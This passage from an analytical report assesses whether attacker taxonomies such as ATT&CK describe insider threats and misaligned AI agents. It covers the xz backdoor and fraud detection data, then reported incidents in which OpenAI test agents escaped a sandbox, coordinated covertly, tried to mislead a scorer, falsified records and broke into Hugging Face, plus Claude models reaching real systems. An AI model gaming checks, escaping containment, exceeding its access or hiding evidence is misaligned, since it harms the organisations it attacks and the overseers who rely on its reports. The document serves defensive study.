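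MITRE is building the new framework from the files of closed cases that organisations send it. Some send five cases and others hundreds. Behavioural scientists and security specialists then code the files by hand in a laboratory cut off from outside networks. MITRE will share the result only with vetted people who run insider-threat programmes. A public list of the signs that investigators look for would be useful to insiders, but restricting access also means that outsiders can't check whether the framework beats ATT&CK. MITRE is also asking organisations for data and funding, so it has some interest in describing the alternatives as inadequate.

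The two MITRE projects may differ less than the rhetoric suggests. In 2024 the Center added what it calls observable human indicators to its knowledge base, so it evidently agrees that a list of techniques is not enough.

MITRE ran experiments with real employees on live company networks in 2008, 2018 and 2021, and its *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat* (2024) summarises three further analyses of the data. The 2018 and 2021 experiments each had 150 participants, who searched for and collected sensitive information. The researchers compared people acting as malicious insiders with people doing the same search as part of their job.

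Participants in the 2021 study came up with 24 ways of getting data out, many of which broke no rule. Many showed up in logs, but the researchers found it difficult to tell malicious uses from the rest, and concluded that looking for exfiltration alone would probably not be worth the effort. They recommend watching for risky activity earlier, when the insider is still finding and gathering material. They also advise against treating work at odd hours as a warning sign unless it is extreme. Feffer and colleagues suggest unusual timing as one of the clues for ambiguous techniques. That advice helps against a stranger with a stolen password, but it may do little against an employee who sometimes works late.

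The researchers also tested whether the order of actions can reveal insiders. They generated 5,957,005 different sequences from about 8,000 activities that they had already identified as possible warning signs, and found 13 sequences that looked useful. Some of those 13 may fit only by chance, because the researchers tested almost six million sequences on a few hundred people. This suggests that a kill chain for insiders would be hard to find.

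Still, the malicious participants in the experiments searched for and collected information differently from people with the same task and honest reasons, and most of the warning signs applied to both office staff and people working at home. MITRE recommends looking for combinations of risky activities in any order, which is close to what Feffer and colleagues call loose correlation. Detecting most of the signs required software monitoring the employee's own computer, so a defender who watched only network traffic would miss them. It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to real cases, because someone acting as a thief for a study has no grudge or debts and risks nothing by being caught.

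### The xz Utils backdoor

The malicious participants in these experiments were at least looking for something to take, but the xz Utils attacker mostly did useful work for more than two years.

xz Utils is a free set of programs for compressing data, and most versions of the Linux operating system include it. For years one volunteer did nearly all the work on it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan opened an account on GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their code, and that autumn began sending in improvements to xz. In 2022 other accounts, which had little history and which many investigators now think were fake, complained on the project's mailing list about slow progress and pressed the volunteer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and by 2023 was publishing new versions.

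In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions that contained a hidden backdoor. On certain Linux systems, the backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands through SSH, the standard program for logging in to servers remotely. Jia Tan and other accounts then urged Linux distributors to adopt the new versions. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the name, or whether it was one person.

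| Step | Does ATT&CK have an entry? |
|---|---|
| Create the Jia Tan persona | Yes: Establish Accounts |
| Send in useful code for over two years | No |
| Press the maintainer to share control | In part: the fake accounts have an entry, the pressure has no close match |
| Become co-maintainer and take over releases | No close match |
| Publish versions with a hidden backdoor | Yes: Supply Chain Compromise |
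| Urge distributors to adopt them | No close match |
| Use the backdoor to enter servers | Yes, but there is no public evidence that anyone did |

Some of these judgements are debatable. An analyst could stretch Valid Accounts to cover the fourth row, as the Center does when it applies that entry to insiders. But ATT&CK defines Valid Accounts as obtaining and abusing the credentials of existing accounts, whereas Jia Tan used their own account, with rights that the project's maintainer had knowingly granted.

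ATT&CK clearly describes two of the six steps that certainly took place, and partly describes a third. It does much better by the usual definition of descriptive coverage, which includes only harmful steps. Fixing bugs, becoming a co-maintainer and asking a distributor to take an update harm nobody. The one plainly harmful step was publishing the backdoored versions, and ATT&CK has a good entry for that. The taxonomy can therefore describe the harm almost perfectly while covering little of how the attacker got into a position to do it.

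MITRE could add an entry for making useful contributions under a false identity, but defenders would have trouble using it because alerts on this technique would almost always be wrong. Thousands of strangers contribute to free software under names that nobody checks, and nearly all of them mean well.

Companies would also have had difficulty detecting the harmful step from their own logs. People who install software usually check that it comes from the real project and hasn't been tampered with on the way, but here the project's authorised maintainer had published it. This is an example of work sabotage, in which someone does harm by deliberately doing their assigned work wrong.

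Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident while measuring the PostgreSQL database's performance on a test version of Linux. Freund noticed that SSH logins were using more processing power than they should and taking about half a second longer, traced the delay to xz, and announced the finding on a public security mailing list on 29 March 2024. This was about five weeks after the first backdoored release. By then the backdoored versions had reached mainly test releases and a few fast-moving distributions, so very few working servers were exposed.

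The discovery depended on luck at least as much as on open-source code being available for anyone to look at. If the backdoor had run a little faster, Freund might have had no reason to look, and the new versions could have gone into the main Linux releases later that year. None of the many security products whose rules carry ATT&CK labels had raised a public alarm in those five weeks.

### Workers hired under false identities

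The xz case is extreme, and few like it are known. North Korean IT workers are much more common, and they also get inside by doing real work. North Korea sends them to apply for remote jobs at foreign companies under false or stolen identities, and their wages help fund the regime.

These workers were most of the malicious insiders that Mandiant traced in 2025, as in 2024. In the Americas, Mandiant's label for most of this activity was among the most common in its cases. Employers in finance, healthcare, government, technology and hospitality hired some of these workers. The median case lasted 122 days before anyone noticed, the same as for espionage, and several lasted more than a year.

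ATT&CK can describe parts of this, such as the fake online accounts or the remote-access software. But in the simplest version of the scheme, the worker applies for a job, does it and receives a salary. The employer has paid someone it didn't mean to hire, probably in breach of sanctions, but there may be no hostile action on its network. Recruitment and payroll staff are best placed to catch the lie because it is in the job application. Mandiant classes these cases as insider threats, which is reasonable, although the workers started as outsiders and entered through a hiring process that worked as designed.

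These cases differ from xz in what the attacker wants. The xz contributor used the trust they had built up to publish a single harmful release. An IT worker who is after a salary needs to keep the job, so they benefit from staying unremarkable for as long as possible. Mandiant says these workers account for part of the recent rise in how long intruders go undetected.

Mandiant also found criminals bribing contractors for passwords or other access to their employers' systems. This falls between an insider attack and the use of a stolen password. ATT&CK describes what happens after the handover fairly well, but the bribe usually happens where no company log could record it.

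### How insider fraud comes to light

Fraud investigators have studied dishonest employees for much longer than computer security teams have, and they have better data on how employers detect dishonest employees. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) has been collecting cases since the 1990s. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases, from 143 countries and territories, that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The report defines occupational fraud as using one's job to enrich oneself by deliberately misusing the employer's resources or assets.

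| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases | Median duration |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| By accident | 4% | 12 months |
| Automated transaction or data monitoring | 3% | 7 months |
| Surveillance or monitoring | 2% | 6 months |
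| Notification by law enforcement | 2% | 24 months |
| External audit | 2% | 18 months |
| Confession | 1% | 14 months |

Employees supplied more than half of the tips, so tips from colleagues exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Customers supplied 21 per cent of the tips and vendors 11 per cent. Automated monitoring, the method closest to what a security team does with ATT&CK, detected 3 per cent of the frauds, fewer than were discovered by accident.

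The figures partly depend on how many employers have automated monitoring and what they set it up to look for, so they don't show that it doesn't work on insiders. When monitoring did find a fraud, it found it sooner, at a median of 7 months instead of 12. But that may be because monitoring is better at finding simple frauds that would have come out early anyway, and ACFE had usable loss figures for only 50 such cases.

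Some kinds of harm can also be hard to detect from computer logs. Corruption, which includes bribes and kickbacks, featured in 45 per cent of cases. Suppose a purchasing manager awards a contract to a friend's company and takes a cut. The manager has the authority to award contracts, and the payment to the friend goes through the normal system. A supplier who lost the bid might suspect something, but the logs would look the same if the friend had simply made the best offer.

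Frauds by more senior people last longer and cost more. The median duration was 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 for managers and 23 for owners and executives. Frauds by owners and executives also cost more than nine times as much as those by ordinary employees. This is not surprising, since seniority brings wider permissions and less oversight.

ACFE's data also give some support to MITRE's point about psychological and social signs. In 84 per cent of cases, the fraudster had shown at least one behavioural red flag, such as living beyond their means. However, investigators recorded the flags after they knew who was guilty, and ACFE has no comparison group of honest employees. Suppose 10 of a company's 1,000 employees are committing fraud, and 20 per cent of the honest ones also show a red flag. The flags would pick out about 8 fraudsters and 198 honest people, so a manager who investigated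 everyone with a flag would be wrong about 96 per cent of the time. A network lookup is a poor alert for the same reason, and adding human signs to a taxonomy doesn't solve this problem. The signs are more useful for deciding which existing suspicions to follow up.

ACFE's fraud cases are good evidence that when insiders cause harm by doing authorised work dishonestly, the person who notices is usually someone who understands the work. The cases aren't a representative sample of what insiders do, because ACFE's members mostly investigate people who wanted money and, as with any collection of incidents, only those that somebody found are included.

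### Do insiders leave catalogued traces anyway?

Defenders who use ATT&CK can reasonably reply that it still helps against insiders who steal or destroy data. It has entries for those actions, and defenders can watch for them without knowing the insider's motives, finances or mood, or how they got their access.

The Center's knowledge base supports this to a fair extent. The insider list includes copying files from shared drives, gathering them in one place, compressing them and sending them out by USB stick or cloud storage. It also includes deleting data and wiping disks. CrowdStrike, which supplied much of the initial data, found that insiders tended to use simple methods and the access they already had. For 42 of the 43 techniques, the list gives at least one kind of log in which a defender might see the activity. The exception is buying access from someone else, which happens outside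 the victim's systems.

Preventing these actions is harder than recording them. For seven of the 43 techniques, including taking screenshots and copying from a shared drive, the Center gives no preventive measure for the technique itself. This is understandable, since employees need to open shared files to do their jobs. Most of the detection advice comes from experience with outsiders. The Center's team says it assumes that many or most of ATT&CK's data sources and mitigations will help against insiders too.

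MITRE's experiments only partly support that assumption, because the traces were often in the logs but hard to tell from normal work. A combination of risky activities is easier to judge. Someone who downloads ten times as much as their colleagues, from projects they don't work on, in the week after they resign, is quite likely to stand out, much more so than someone who takes a few files from their own project.

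The reply holds up fairly well for bulk theft and destruction, where an insider has to do something that their job rarely calls for. It is weak for small thefts of data that the person handles anyway. It doesn't really address work sabotage or corruption, because the harmful act there is itself authorised work. When a manager approves an inflated invoice from a friend, the accounting system records an approval by someone with the right to give it. Nobody can tell that anything is wrong without knowing what the goods should have cost.

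## When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, did the taxonomies fit?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. OpenAI describes this in its technical report as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The agents were pursuing goals that OpenAI didn't intend and left thousands of traces, so the incident is probably the best test so far of whether attacker taxonomies can describe misaligned agents.

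### A test with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to write an attack that exploits it. A working attack lets the agent read a "flag", a hidden piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its products' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, and relied on isolation to prevent accidents. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment with no direct internet access, but could fetch software packages from an internal service called Artifactory.

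Many of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be attacked through the given flaw, and 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox.

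OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what happened. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to send each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on public sale.

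The agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours of finding each other, they worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that got the flag in an unintended way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how this scorer worked.

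OpenAI's report gives a simpler motive, that the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions online. They did copy solutions, but Wijk and colleagues' explanation is more convincing, because an agent that can already calculate the flag has little need to steal it. The agents didn't need to attack anyone, since OpenAI wasn't running the check they were trying to get round and they could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

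Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught some of the agents' errors and expect they missed others. Their explanation of the motive for the attack is therefore less certain than the basic facts of the intrusion, which OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed from their own systems.

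### How the intrusion unfolded

The main message board started on 8 July, when an agent posted a request for help in the package service. The agent had decided its task was impossible and had noticed that other agents would see short messages left there. Posting required only the permissions for installing packages. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Agents also found a previously unknown flaw in the package service and used it to reach the internet. On 9 July they took over a testing application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. This gave them a base outside OpenAI. The next day, one agent found working Hugging Face logins exposed online and posted them on the board.

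Early on 11 July, the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's systems disclose passwords when they processed it. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects and joined in. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a worker, a machine that processes datasets for Hugging Face's users. Less than 13 hours later, the agents had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. By the time Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, they had run code on 41 production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

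The table below gives the nearest ATT&CK tactic for each of the main steps, including some that agents had taken inside OpenAI in June.

| What the agents did | Nearest ATT&CK tactic |
|---|---|
| Left messages for one another in the package service | No close match |
| Swept the internal network for open services | Discovery |
| Created administrator accounts on the package service | Persistence |
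| Broke out of the sandbox | Privilege Escalation |
| Searched the web for exposed Hugging Face logins | Reconnaissance |
| Uploaded a malicious dataset | Initial Access |
| Ran commands on Hugging Face's workers | Execution |
| Gathered passwords and keys | Credential Access |
| Spread to other clusters | Lateral Movement |
| Relayed orders to the workers through a public dataset | Command and Control |
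| Copied out source code and private data | Exfiltration |
| Risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for other agents | No match |
| Tried to mislead the automated scorer | No close match |

Ten of the 13 steps fit, each under a different tactic. The kill chain also describes the Hugging Face part of the story well. The agents looked for a way in, built a malicious dataset, delivered it, exploited a flaw, installed a control program, sent it orders and took data, which covers all seven phases in order.

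The agents used the message board to ask each other for help. Command and Control would have to be stretched to cover this, because it describes an intruder directing machines they have compromised, and nobody had compromised these agents. As with the xz backdoor, the steps that fit ATT&CK badly did little direct harm but made the later harm possible. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents on the board reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached.

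### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before anyone knew who was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that an autonomous agent system carried out the attack from start to finish, but that the company didn't know which model the system used. The company had reported the attack to the police, as it would have done with any other intruder.

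For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary intrusion in one important respect, because the agents were outsiders. They had no work to do there and Hugging Face hadn't given them an account for the purpose, so they had to break in. The taxonomies are built to describe that situation, so it isn't surprising that they fitted.

Hugging Face detected the attack, but not immediately. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the agents' early reconnaissance showed up as low-confidence probes, each too minor to escalate. Hugging Face says a language model that sifts its security alerts flagged the compromise by correlating separate signals. This resembles the loose correlation that Feffer and colleagues recommend for ambiguous techniques. The worst of the attack fell on a weekend. One of the company's fixes was to ensure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of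 the week, which suggests that somebody could have acted sooner.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay, reconstructs 17,613 actions taken between 9 and 13 July and sorts them into nine phases. The Italian website noze gives a daily breakdown in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, with the most actions, 7,677, on 11 July.

*揭秘AI入侵Hugging Face全过程* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports that Hugging Face concluded a human team could have used the same weaknesses, but that the scale and persistence of the attempts were different. The site also reports that Hugging Face's first automated analysis found only about a quarter of the leaked data. A company can therefore have a name for a step such as exfiltration, and know that it happened, but still badly underestimate its extent.

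### Two vendors map the same attack

Two security companies published their own mappings of the incident to ATT&CK and ATLAS. Elastic, whose detection rules Virkud and colleagues studied, listed nine techniques, not counting sub-techniques. Deepwatch, which monitors customers' networks, listed ten.

| Part of the attack | Elastic | Deepwatch |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Exploit Public-Facing Application; AI Supply Chain Compromise (ATLAS) | The same two |
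| Running commands | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| Collecting passwords and keys | Unsecured Credentials (separate entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS) | Unsecured Credentials (ATT&CK only); Steal Application Access Token |
| Gaining rights and spreading | Valid Accounts; Remote Services | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation; Exploitation of Remote Services |
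| Exploring | Container and Resource Discovery | None |
| Controlling machines | Application Layer Protocol | Web Service; Dynamic Resolution |
| Hindering defenders | None | Impair Defenses |

The two lists contain 15 different entries between them, and four appear in both. Some of the difference is reasonable, because Deepwatch wrote before the fuller reports came out and included the escape from OpenAI's sandbox, whereas Elastic concentrated on Hugging Face. But neither list includes a technique for exfiltration, although the purpose of the attack was to copy data out and ATT&CK has plenty of entries for that.

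Elastic and Deepwatch both sell protection against this kind of attack, so neither has much reason to publish an account of an incident that its tools or taxonomy can't handle. Elastic says its existing rules cover multiple stages of the attack. But it worked from public descriptions, and it used mock data to replay the intrusion through its alert-sorting product. This shows that the rules are relevant, but not that they would have fired on the real intrusion in time. Elastic is fairly open about these limits and says it isn't claiming complete coverage.

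Deepwatch's most doubtful label is Impair Defenses, which now looks wrong, or at least unproven. Deepwatch took the thousands of pointless actions to be decoys, mixed in with the real ones to overwhelm monitoring tools and confuse human responders. It did so understandably, since Hugging Face's first announcement had also mentioned "decoy activity". But Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* points out that most of the recovered actions belonged to failed attempts. An agent that keeps trying things that don't work produces a lot of noise without intending to confuse anyone.

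Some agents did try to hide what they had done. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* reports attempts to delete evidence. It is an independent study of more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents left on public websites. Wijk and colleagues found falsified records in at least 96 of their transcripts, though all the cases they saw were small tests. Whenever they saw agents reason about falsifying records, the agents were trying to get past the automated scorer. OpenAI likewise found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

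This matters for the mapping because ATT&CK's tactics describe the attacker's goals. If a human intruder deletes a log, an analyst can usually assume they don't want to be caught. An agent may delete the same log because it expects a lower score for what the log contains. The analyst would probably pick a sensible technique but misjudge whom the agent was hiding from.

Elastic also lists signs, which it credits to Hugging Face's responders, that the attacker was not a careful human:

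- repeating actions that had already succeeded, sometimes seconds later
- following a skilled move with a malformed or pointless command
- taking inefficient routes that no person would choose, such as using production systems to solve test questions
- including the names of test tasks in searches
- entering large amounts of incoherent or made-up text
- leaving encryption keys and other evidence behind

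These signs describe how the attacker worked, not what it did, so none of them is an ATT&CK technique. They help an investigator identify the kind of attacker, which a list of techniques does badly. They are less useful as alarms because broken scripts also repeat themselves, and Elastic advises using the signs only as context for stronger evidence. Several of the signs are mistakes, so they may become rarer as models improve.

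### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI had much more warning than Hugging Face, and the first signs came from agents doing ordinary tasks. On 12 May, during training, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents came across such notes the next day and began adding their own, until the service became a message board. They exploited no flaw to do this, only used the shared login that OpenAI had given them all for fetching packages.

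By 26 May, some agents had found a way to the internet through the package service. Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report doesn't include what the team did about it.

The first security alert in the report came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, in which a program checks a network for services it might connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

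On 4 July, the agents overloaded the package service and it went down. An alert the next day led responders to an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's developer about the flaw. The evaluations restarted on 7 July, and early the next day agents were back on the internet.

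OpenAI's report mentions no further alert until 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. That alert was for unusual activity by accounts connected to the package service. Agents had triggered it by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, and this attack had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

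On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because an intruder had stolen them. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

### Vocabulary, detection or judgement?

On 27 June, the monitoring tool caught a port sweep, which is a standard ATT&CK technique called Network Service Discovery. The responders also identified the message board, even though ATT&CK has no good entry for it. They understood roughly what was going on two weeks before any agent ran a command on Hugging Face's systems, but the people on duty decided that it could continue.

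OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. But a port sweep is much less alarming when it comes from a hacking test, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers. Context usually helps people interpret an ambiguous technique, but here it misled them by suggesting an innocent explanation. This was a failure of discrimination, one of the three measures of fit, and people made it after software had shown them the right evidence.

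The 5 July response is harder to judge. The responders dealt competently with things ATT&CK has names for, such as the unauthorised account and the administrator access, but they didn't deal with the agents' sharing of what they had learned. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response were not aware of the message board or its significance at the time, even though the staff who handled the June alert had seen it.

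A familiar name might have helped staff pass that information on. Any security manager would know something was wrong on hearing "unauthorised administrator account", but not on hearing "agents are leaving each other notes". OpenAI makes a related point when it writes that agents' behaviours "do not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". But on-call staff also fail to pass on things that have familiar names, so this one case is weak evidence that vocabulary was the problem.

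Between 8 and 13 July, detection seems to have failed as well. The agents' traffic went out through a service that they were allowed to use, and the report mentions no alarm at OpenAI while hundreds of them attacked another company. (OpenAI later found that a model it uses to review agents' actions in its products would have flagged most of the dangerous ones, but this reviewer wasn't running in the tests.)

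Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, argues that the incident was mainly a failure of governance. It considers most of the techniques familiar from human attacks, and is more worried that OpenAI removed safeguards without enough monitoring or preparation to compensate. It also says the incident doesn't show that AI systems have developed human-like intent. The events of 27 June strongly support the argument about governance. But better governance would have had to include telling staff which behaviour should stop a hacking test. A list of hacking techniques can't be used for that, because the test is meant to produce those techniques.

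### The same techniques, but not one at a time

OpenAI writes in its report that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". It also warns organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, proceed linearly or are limited by how much a few people can pay attention to. These statements are compatible because the first is mainly about which defences still matter, such as limiting access and separating systems, and the second is about how an attack unfolds.

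ATT&CK handles the second point fairly well, because its tactics come in no fixed order and an analyst can record several at once. The kill chain's seven phases also describe what happened at Hugging Face, but it fits less well because its main premise is that blocking one phase stops the attack. OpenAI blocked the agents' route through the package service in early July, and the agents found another within about a day of the tests restarting. At Hugging Face, the agents' first attempts to get credentials failed, and they switched to a different method. A human team also tries again after a setback, but hundreds of agents can try many alternatives at the same time and tell each other which ones work.

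All this activity should also make such an attack easier to notice, since every failed attempt could trigger an alert. But this helps the defender only if someone can read the alerts. Hugging Face managed this by using AI to sort them, and Elastic recommends the same.

### What a hacking test selects for

This incident is only weak evidence that the taxonomies describe misaligned agents well, because these agents were taking a hacking test. When a hacking test goes badly wrong, the damage will probably involve hacking, so the incident tells us little about how agents might cause harm during other kinds of test.

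Several details of the set-up pushed the agents towards behaviour that ATT&CK lists. Their tasks were to write exploits, and OpenAI had removed the filters that normally stop its models from dangerous hacking. Wijk and colleagues think the tasks led agents to the package service, because an agent trying to exploit a program will often think of downloading another version of it. OpenAI later gave models the same test with the instructions and software its products use, and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

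However, some agents also used attackers' techniques during ordinary tasks that weren't hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent that had to complete a spreadsheet couldn't open the linked files, so it tried to compromise the package service to reach them. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social media site. The site had no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, because it sometimes earned a reward.

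In each of these cases, the agent faced an obstacle to finishing its task. The spreadsheet agent had no internet access, and the social media agent had no button for changing the time. When agents could get what they wanted with the access they already had, as when they left notes with the shared login, they used no technique that ATT&CK describes. This suggests that a misaligned agent will look like an intruder mainly when it faces an obstacle. The Hugging Face attack involved many obstacles, which is a large part of why the taxonomies fit it so well.

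### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records and find that its Claude models had also got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in hacking evaluations built by the same outside partner. In each, the model was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, as is usual for such tests.

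Anthropic announced three of the cases on 30 July. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, one published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and one scanned roughly 9,000 targets. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the models exploited common weaknesses such as poor passwords, and that Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm. ATT&CK has entries for everything the models did in these three cases.

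Even so, two of the three organisations didn't know anyone had been in their systems until Anthropic told them. They had missed the kind of attack the taxonomies describe best, in which outsiders use well-known techniques against common weaknesses.

The models' situation also differed from that of OpenAI's agents. *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (Horne, 2026) explains that Anthropic calls its case a failure of containment, while OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to escape. Claude had been instructed to attack and told that the targets were simulated, whereas OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead. Anthropic has an interest in drawing this distinction, and admits that its models' behaviour fell short of ideal, but the difference is real. A victim couldn't have seen it in the logs, because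 password guesses by a misinformed agent and a misaligned one look the same there.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from evaluations and training that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no other case as serious. This is some evidence that break-ins of this kind are rare outside hacking tests. But the first stage of the search filtered for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed only the transcripts that had them. The search would therefore have missed an agent that falsified a test result without going online.

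## Which steps of an attack could an agent with legitimate access skip?

Suppose a software company gives an AI agent a junior developer's job. The agent may read the company's code repositories, run tests and propose changes, which a person approves or rejects. It has its own account and works on a machine inside the company's network. It can download software packages from a few outside sites but has no login for the production systems, which customers use.

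If this agent pursued a goal that the company didn't intend, it would already have access that an outside intruder might need several steps to gain. How much of ATT&CK it could skip would depend on its goal.

### The tactics in order

MITRE defines each of the 15 Enterprise tactics by what the adversary "is trying to" do. An agent with legitimate access would need to make these attempts much less often.

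| Tactic | The adversary's aim | Would the coding agent need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning | No. The company's code and documents describe its systems |
| Resource Development | Set up accounts, servers or tools | No, unless it needs somewhere outside to put data |
| Initial Access | Get into the network | No. The company gave it an account |
| Execution | Run malicious code | It runs code all day as part of its job |
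| Persistence | Keep a foothold | No, as long as the company keeps giving it work |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions | Only if the harm requires permissions it lacks |
| Stealth | Hide actions or make them look normal | Usually not. Most of its actions are normal |
| Defense Impairment | Break security mechanisms and tools | Only if one of them is in the way |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords | Only if it needs another account |
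| Discovery | Learn about the environment | It does this as part of its job |
| Lateral Movement | Move to other systems | Only if the target is on a system it can't reach |
| Collection | Gather data | It does this as part of its job |
| Command and Control | Direct compromised machines from elsewhere | No. It is already on the machine |
| Exfiltration | Steal data | Yes, for theft |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data | Yes, for destruction |

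The agent doesn't normally need six of the tactics, and its job covers another three. It needs four more only where its access falls short. It needs the remaining two, exfiltration and impact, only to steal or damage something.

Some of these answers are debatable. Persistence would matter if the company shut the agent down after every task and the agent's goals outlasted the task. Execution is hard to classify because MITRE's definition requires malicious code, and a test suite isn't malicious, although running either may produce a similar log entry.

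Command and control is more clearly a step that an agent could skip. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, point out that an agent inside a network might choose its own course of action without contacting a controller. They are mainly worried about a human attacker who gains influence over a company's agent, but the point is stronger if there is no attacker, because the agent has nobody to take orders from.

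Experience with human insiders suggests that the four conditional tactics will matter fairly often. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a comparison of AI and human insiders, Martin and Mercer (2025) note that human insiders typically acquire more access than their role gives them. Some presumably get it by asking. If an agent asks for wider permissions and someone agrees, no technique appears in the logs, because the access is legitimate by the time the agent uses it.

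### Ordinary work that looks like an intrusion

Skipping a tactic removes a chance to detect the agent. When the agent performs a tactic as part of its job, the action is still logged, but the log entry looks the same whether or not the agent is doing the job honestly.

Security teams already have trouble telling an agent's legitimate work from an attack. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (The Hacker News, 2026), a security vendor describes coding agents that open command shells, read password stores, create network tunnels and run security tools as part of legitimate work. Its detection software could not distinguish this activity from the early stages of an intrusion. The vendor reviewed about 16.9 million alerts, of which some 73,000 involved AI tools or agents. It classed 94.1 per cent of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8 per cent as genuine risks and 0.02 per cent (about 15 alerts)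 as real attacks.

These figures are good evidence that alerts on agents are usually false alarms, but much weaker evidence that misaligned agents are rare. The vendor counted an alert as a real attack only if it confirmed a compromise, and as noise if the activity was legitimate, so an alert on an agent that did harm within its permissions would probably have been counted as noise.

ATT&CK's advice shows how much detection depends on the attacker using an account that wouldn't normally access the data. To catch theft from private code repositories, MITRE suggests looking for bulk or unusual downloads by "non-developer or privileged accounts", often after a strange login. This makes sense for catching an outsider with an accountant's password, but a coding agent has a developer's account, logs in the same way every time and has to download whole repositories to do its job.

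### Three harms

The agent might copy confidential data out of the company, destroy the production database or deliberately report a false test result. Some of these harms require more steps beyond the agent's normal work than others.

| Harm | What the agent does within its job | What it does beyond its job | Does the harm end in catalogued behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying confidential data out | Reads the repositories | Sends the data to an outside destination | Yes: Exfiltration Over Web Service, for example |
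| Destroying the production database | Reads code that describes the database | Gains access to production, then deletes the database | Yes: Data Destruction |
| Reporting a false test result | Runs the tests and writes a report | Writes something untrue in the report | Perhaps not. It may contain no catalogued step at all |

An agent stealing data still has to get it out of the company. MITRE lists several ways to do this, including through ordinary web services and code repositories. The agent's reading may look innocent, but a coding job doesn't usually require sending private code to an account outside the company.

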